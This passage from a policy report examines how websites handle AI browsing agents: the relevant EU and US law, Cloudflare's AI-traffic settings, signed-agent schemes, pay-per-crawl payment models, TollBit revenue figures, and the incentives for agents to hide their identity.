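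The data-mining exception matters more for crawlers than for agents. It covers automated analysis that produces information such as patterns and trends. An agent comparing the wording of 1,000 rental contracts might qualify, but one buying a ticket would not. Rights holders who want to opt out works published online must do so in a machine-readable form. A separate exception lets research organizations and cultural institutions mine works for scientific research even if the rights holder objects. By contrast, a site can use robots.txt to exclude researchers as well as AI companies.

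A website may be able to ban all automated visits by contract, which opting out of data mining does not do. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's highest court considered a price-comparison site that had collected flight data from Ryanair's website. It held that EU database law does not prevent the owner of a database which that law does not protect from restricting its use by contract. National law determines whether the visitor has accepted such a contract.

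### Must an agent identify itself?

No US federal or EU law appears to impose a general duty on an agent to tell a website that it is an agent. The closest laws protect people from being misled. The AI Act's disclosure rule would apply if an agent chatted with a human customer-service worker, but probably not if it only requested pages from a server. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to deceive a person in the state about its artificial identity in order to influence a sale or a vote. Because this law also concerns communication with people, it would be hard to apply to an agent that only clicks through a checkout.

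A contract can fill this gap. Amazon's Conditions of Use, for example, require agents to give their names. The signed requests described in the previous section are one way to comply, but no law requires operators to use them.

Staying silent is also legally safer than lying. A site has better evidence of deception if an agent denies being automated when asked than if it never announces itself. Comet's Chrome-like identification falls between the two. It was partly accurate, because Comet is built on Chromium, the same open-source software as Chrome, but it left out the fact Amazon had asked for.

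## Who should decide which agents get in, and on what terms?

A US website may generally refuse an agent, but it often can't recognize one, so the legal right to refuse doesn't settle how sites and agents should deal with each other. Most proposals follow one of four rules, which a site could combine.

| Rule | Who gains | Who does more work |
|---|---|---|
| Treat an agent as its user's browser | Users, and operators of any size | Sites, which serve more automated visits and deal with agents' mistakes |
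| Let each site decide | Sites that customers can't easily replace | Operators, which negotiate with many sites, and users, who have to find out where their agent works |
| Admit identified agents only | Established operators, and sites that want someone to hold responsible | Operators, which sign requests, and sites, which check them |
| Charge for access | Sites with content that agents need, and payment companies | Operators, which manage payments and probably pass the cost on to users |

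### Treating an agent as its user's browser

Under this rule, a site would have to let an agent do whatever its user could do there by hand. Perplexity takes roughly this position when it compares its shopping assistant to Safari, and Wu's proposed presumption of authorization comes close to it.

The best argument for the rule is that the agent's user is often a customer. Galilee, Papper and Galloni write in *Building an open Agentic Internet*, a Cloudflare post, "Block it and you block your customer." They don't fully support the rule, because they also want each site to be able to keep out agents it dislikes.

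Some sites may not admit agents without a rule, even if blocking them loses customers, because they profit from making customers do the work themselves. Doctorow (2026) criticizes plans that work only if everyone else gives up their own advantages, and applies the criticism to AI agents in *Agents vs ecommerce*. In online shopping, Doctorow writes, "opacity is a feature, not a bug." A store that earns more when prices are hard to compare has little reason to admit software that compares them.

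In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) call it "naive" to see agents simply as users. They compare an agent to an insurance broker or a real estate agent, who may act on incomplete information and do something the client didn't want. Agents also use sites differently. A person might check an airfare three times a day, while an agent that checks every ten minutes makes 144 visits, and nobody sees an ad on any of them. An airline could limit the load by setting the same daily cap for people and agents, but a news site that depends on ads would still lose revenue.

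Something close to this rule already applies to many local agents, because sites often can't tell them from their users. The Ninth Circuit's ruling has also made it harder to sue the agents' operators under the main anti-hacking law.

### Letting each site decide

Amazon, eBay and many publishers want to choose which agents may enter their sites. Their interests differ too much for a single policy. Galilee and colleagues give the examples of a software company that wants agents to discover and recommend its product, and a publisher that wants to admit only agents that pay.

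Publishers may want different rules for the same bots. *One size doesn't fit all* (Alvey, 2026) describes what customers of WordPress VIP, which hosts large websites, might need. One customer might admit every bot except Perplexity's because the customer is negotiating a deal with Perplexity. Another might already have a deal with Perplexity but need to block OpenAI. Many want to send all bots to TollBit, a company that charges bots for access.

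The main objection to letting sites decide is that their decisions also bind users, who have no say in them. If a small shop refuses agents, its customers can easily go elsewhere. Competition gives users less protection when a store dominates its market, even though its refusal affects more people. Such a store loses few customers by refusing agents, and it can keep out rival agents while promoting its own.

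Many site owners also keep their security company's default settings, which gives that company much of the power the rule is meant to give owners.

### Cloudflare's new settings

In July 2026 Cloudflare divided AI traffic into three categories based on what the software does (*New options to manage AI traffic*, 2026). Even customers on its free plan can control each category separately.

- **Search** covers crawlers that index pages to answer questions later.
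- **Agent** covers software that acts for a person in real time, including both browsing agents and bots that fetch a page for a chatbot.
- **Training** covers crawlers that collect material to train or fine-tune AI models.

For each category, a site owner can allow the traffic, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare's software detects which pages have ads. A block covers both verified and unverified bots that Cloudflare places in that category.

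Since September 15, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains have blocked agents and training crawlers on pages with ads but allowed search crawlers. According to Lacsina, in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today*, the same defaults apply to existing free customers who had not chosen their own settings by that date. These defaults go further than the 2025 default, which targeted training crawlers.

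The defaults treat ads as a sign that a site's owner wants human visitors, The Decoder explains. A recognized agent could use a hotel's ad-free booking page but could not read a travel magazine's review of the hotel if ads appeared beside it. But ads are a crude guide to what the owner wants. A shop with a few ads next to its products would turn away agents trying to buy those products.

When a crawler has several purposes, Cloudflare applies the strictest setting that covers any of those purposes. It names Googlebot, Applebot and BingBot as crawlers that can have more than one purpose, so a site that blocks training could also block a crawler it needs for search. This puts pressure on Google and others to use a separate crawler for each purpose. Until they do, a site owner who doesn't understand the setting could lose search traffic.

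The Agent category is also broad. It includes both agents that place orders and chatbots that summarize buying guides, and a shop might welcome the first but not the second. On November 4, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced that site owners can now set a different rule for each of the most popular personal agents. This partly meets Alvey's request for control over each service, but Alvey also wanted sites to decide which content each service gets, for what purpose and on what terms.

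Another new feature shows site owners when a recognized assistant logs in or signs up, and for which account. Requests from assistants that Cloudflare doesn't recognize "appear as ordinary traffic", according to its *Changelog*. These controls therefore work best against the agents that are easiest to recognize, including those that identify themselves.

### Admitting only identified agents

Amazon already requires agents to identify themselves. In *Know Your Agent*, Tom Loosemore (2026), a partner at the consultancy Public Digital, recommends a similar rule to public services and established businesses. He proposes that a service first check the operator's signature and refuse any agent without one. The service would then check whether the user's permission covers the exact action, and finally check its own limits.

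This rule makes it possible to hold someone responsible. If an agent orders 200 pairs of shoes by mistake, its signature identifies an operator the shop can contact, and a record of the user's permission helps show who should pay. If the shop has neither, its only contact may be a customer who denies placing the order.

A website open to the public can't demand a signature from every visitor, because people don't have one. An unsigned agent can therefore access the site the same way a person does. Loosemore acknowledges that some agents will work inside the customer's own browser and may be "indistinguishable from the customer". A strict signature requirement is thus practical mainly for interfaces that only software uses.

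For everything else, Loosemore suggests limiting the action itself, with spending caps, a fresh confirmation before anything unusual, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These measures work whether or not the service has detected an agent. They also inconvenience people, so a shop would probably reserve them for expensive or irreversible orders.

### Who approves the agents

Few site owners can investigate hundreds of operators to decide whose signatures to trust, so many rely on a network company's list. Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of the web, classifies AI crawlers and also sells tools to block or charge them, according to its *AI Crawl Control*.

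These roles conflict. If Cloudflare moved a product from its Search category to Agent, the product would lose access to pages with ads on every site that uses the new defaults. The same decision could increase demand for Cloudflare's paid-access tools. No published evidence shows that Cloudflare has classified a bot to increase that demand, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

Approval programs can also favor large operators. According to Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, an operator seeking recognition from Cloudflare must apply, meet its policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic. Cloudflare removes agents whose traffic dries up. A new agent may therefore need approval to get the traffic that approval requires. Agent Community accepts that this vetting keeps the label trustworthy for Cloudflare's customers, but regards it as gatekeeping for everyone else.

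Galilee and colleagues reply that the underlying standards are open and anyone can implement them. Site owners can choose their own identity providers, payment processors and agent partners, and Cloudflare says it has no privileged access to the systems its customers use.

A site can check a Web Bot Auth signature without being a Cloudflare customer, which is a good answer to the charge that Cloudflare owns the technology. But the standard doesn't determine which signers a site should trust or what happens to an agent by default, and Cloudflare makes those decisions for a large part of the web.

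Competition limits that power over site owners more than over operators. A dissatisfied owner can switch to a rival such as Akamai, which works with TollBit and another payment company, Skyfire. An operator's users want to visit sites on every network, so the operator has to satisfy Cloudflare, Akamai and any other company whose list those sites rely on.

Agent Community proposes a neutral directory owned by none of the companies that check signatures. This would spare small operators some repeated applications, but someone would still have to pay for the vetting and handle complaints about impostors. A simpler improvement would be for Cloudflare to drop the traffic minimum for operators that can show who they are, and set low rate limits for them until they had a record of good conduct.

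Komaitis and Chowdhury also worry about concentration among agents. If most people reach the web through one company's agent, that company can decide which shops they see. They want agents and services to work together well enough that users can switch agents. A rule that made approval very expensive would work against this by leaving users with fewer agents to choose from.

### Charging for access

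Cloudflare, TollBit and some publishers want agents and crawlers to pay. Lohe (2026) argues in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway* that websites have long traded content for human attention, and that agents break this bargain because they don't look at ads. Lohe adds that AI crawlers make between a hundred and tens of thousands of page requests for every visitor they send back.

A posted price can also help small operators. Olivia Joslin, a founder of TollBit, gives the example of a five-person company that has raised $2 million. It doesn't have time to negotiate with every publisher, and the publishers would earn too little from it to make that worthwhile. With a posted price, the company could just pay for the pages it needs.

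Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl works this way for crawlers. The publisher sets a price of at least $0.001 per page and can charge more for some content. Cloudflare bills the AI company, keeps an undisclosed share and pays the publisher the rest. According to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026), the service was still in closed beta in November, and Cloudflare had not named any crawler that paid through it. Amazon's cloud division offers a similar per-request charge.

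Cloudflare's newer Monetization Gateway extends the idea to data, software tools and other resources. It uses x402, an open payment protocol named after the web's status code for "Payment Required". An agent that requests a page first receives a price, then repeats the request with a payment attached. Cloudflare checks the payment before the request reaches the site's own server. The payments use stablecoins, digital tokens whose value tracks an ordinary currency. Lohe explains that such small charges were impractical with older payment systems because collecting them cost more than they brought in. The gateway had reached a closed beta by October, according to *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* (Southern, 2026).

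A charge for each request is easy to audit, since the publisher can compare it with the site's own logs. But the charge is the same whatever the buyer does with the page. A chatbot company can pay $0.001 for a page once, store a copy and answer 10,000 questions from it, which works out to a ten-millionth of a dollar per answer. A browsing agent that opens the page for one person pays 10,000 times as much per answer. Cloudflare's Pay Per Use charges for each use instead, but it relies on buyers to report how often they used the content.

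The other serious objection is that charging shuts out people who have a good reason to visit but little money. A researcher who needs 10 million pages would owe $10,000 at the minimum price. A shopper would hardly notice paying 4 cents for an agent to open 40 pages, though few shops would want to charge someone who came to buy something.

### What sites earn from it

The best revenue figures come from TollBit. Nearly 20% of its almost 7,000 publisher sites had earned money from its bot paywall by spring 2026, according to Digiday's *The Washington Post’s Arc XP adds TollBit to help publishers make money*. Those sites made between hundreds and tens of thousands of dollars a month, but TollBit didn't say how many were near the top of that range. More than 5,500 sites had earned nothing.

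TollBit sells a service that charges AI visitors for access, and its founders expect these payments to become publishers' main source of revenue. But Joslin, one of the founders, acknowledged that the money was "not going to make their year", as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Publishers urged to embrace future where bot readers provide majority of revenue*.

Traffic figures suggest why the sums are small. TollBit's *Monetize AI companies that scrape your website for free* counts more than 22 billion AI scrapes in the first half of 2026. TollBit directed 2.6 billion of them to its paywall, but the page doesn't state how many led to a payment. If each had paid $0.001, the total would have been $2.6 million, or about $60 a month for each of 7,000 sites. Publishers can set higher prices, but most bots probably left without paying.

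Large publishers can earn far more through direct deals. Rijo cites OpenAI's reported agreement with News Corp, worth more than $250 million over five years. To earn the same $50 million a year at the minimum price, a publisher would need 50 billion paid page requests, more than TollBit's entire network would receive in a year at its recent rate.

Other forms of payment are still experimental. Google is testing payments for contributions to its AI products, and Microsoft runs a content marketplace. These programs differ from Cloudflare's in how they pay, how much control they give owners and what they report (Southern, 2026, *Google's AI Payment Pilot Vs. Cloudflare & Microsoft Models*). Cloudflare's chief executive has said that OpenAI pays for hints that tell its crawler when pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). This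 income doesn't depend on blocking anyone, because the hints save the buyer from fetching the same page twice.

### Does a fee reward hiding?

If a site charges only the agents that identify themselves, an operator can avoid the fee by staying anonymous. Let *f* be the fee for a batch of pages and *b* the value of any better access that identified agents get. Let *h* be the cost of hiding, *q* the chance of a penalty and *L* its size. If anonymous visitors get in free, hiding pays when

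*f* − *b* > *h* + *qL*.

The cost of hiding varies greatly. TollBit's *The Data Acquisition Stack Scraping Your Site* (2026) reports that advanced scraping services charge up to $22.50 per 1,000 pages. Hiding may add no cost for a local agent that sites already mistake for its user. The table does not include penalties or better access.

| Visitor | Fee per page | Fee per 1,000 pages | Cost of hiding | Saved by hiding |
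|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler using the most expensive service | $0.001 | $1 | $22.50 | Nothing (it loses $21.50) |
| Crawler using the most expensive service | $0.05 | $50 | $22.50 | $27.50 |
| Local agent that sites don't recognize | $0.001 | $1 | About $0 | $1 |

A low fee can therefore attract crawlers that now spend heavily on scraping services. But TollBit sells an alternative to those services, so it has a reason to quote the highest price for scraping. Hiding also costs much less on poorly defended sites. Even the smallest fee gives a local agent a reason not to identify itself.

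Penalties for hiding mainly deter large operators. Suppose an agent opens 30 pages per purchase, and hiding saves 3 cents at the minimum fee. An operator with a million purchases saves $30,000. If hiding carries a 1% chance of a dispute that costs $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000, so the operator is better off paying the fee. A developer with a thousand purchases saves only $30 but probably faces no risk of a lawsuit, so it still gains by hiding. The fee would then fall mostly on the companies that are easiest to hold responsible.

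Better access can give bot operators a reason to pay instead of scraping. TollBit's other founder, Toshit Panigrahi, thinks blocking alone only leads to bots that are better at avoiding it, but that defenses are still useful because they make scraping slow and unreliable. Panigrahi says scraping an article takes four to 64 seconds and may need several tries, while a paying customer gets it, with a license, in a tenth of a second. Southern reports that sites may also charge less to agents that explain their visits.

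An outright ban creates a stronger incentive to hide than a small fee does, because an agent identified under a ban gets no access. Cloudflare's new default has this weakness, since it blocks agents that Cloudflare recognizes from pages with ads but lets in those that pass for people.

A site could charge for heavy use instead of for being an agent, so that agents aren't penalized for identifying themselves. Galilee and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit that publishes data could block any person or bot that exceeds its rate limit and let them pay to continue. If every account got 200 free pages a day and paid $0.001 for each additional page, most people would never pay, and an agent would gain nothing by pretending to be a person. The method is less reliable on sites without log-ins, which would have to count pages by IP address and could charge one student for pages read by a whole university.
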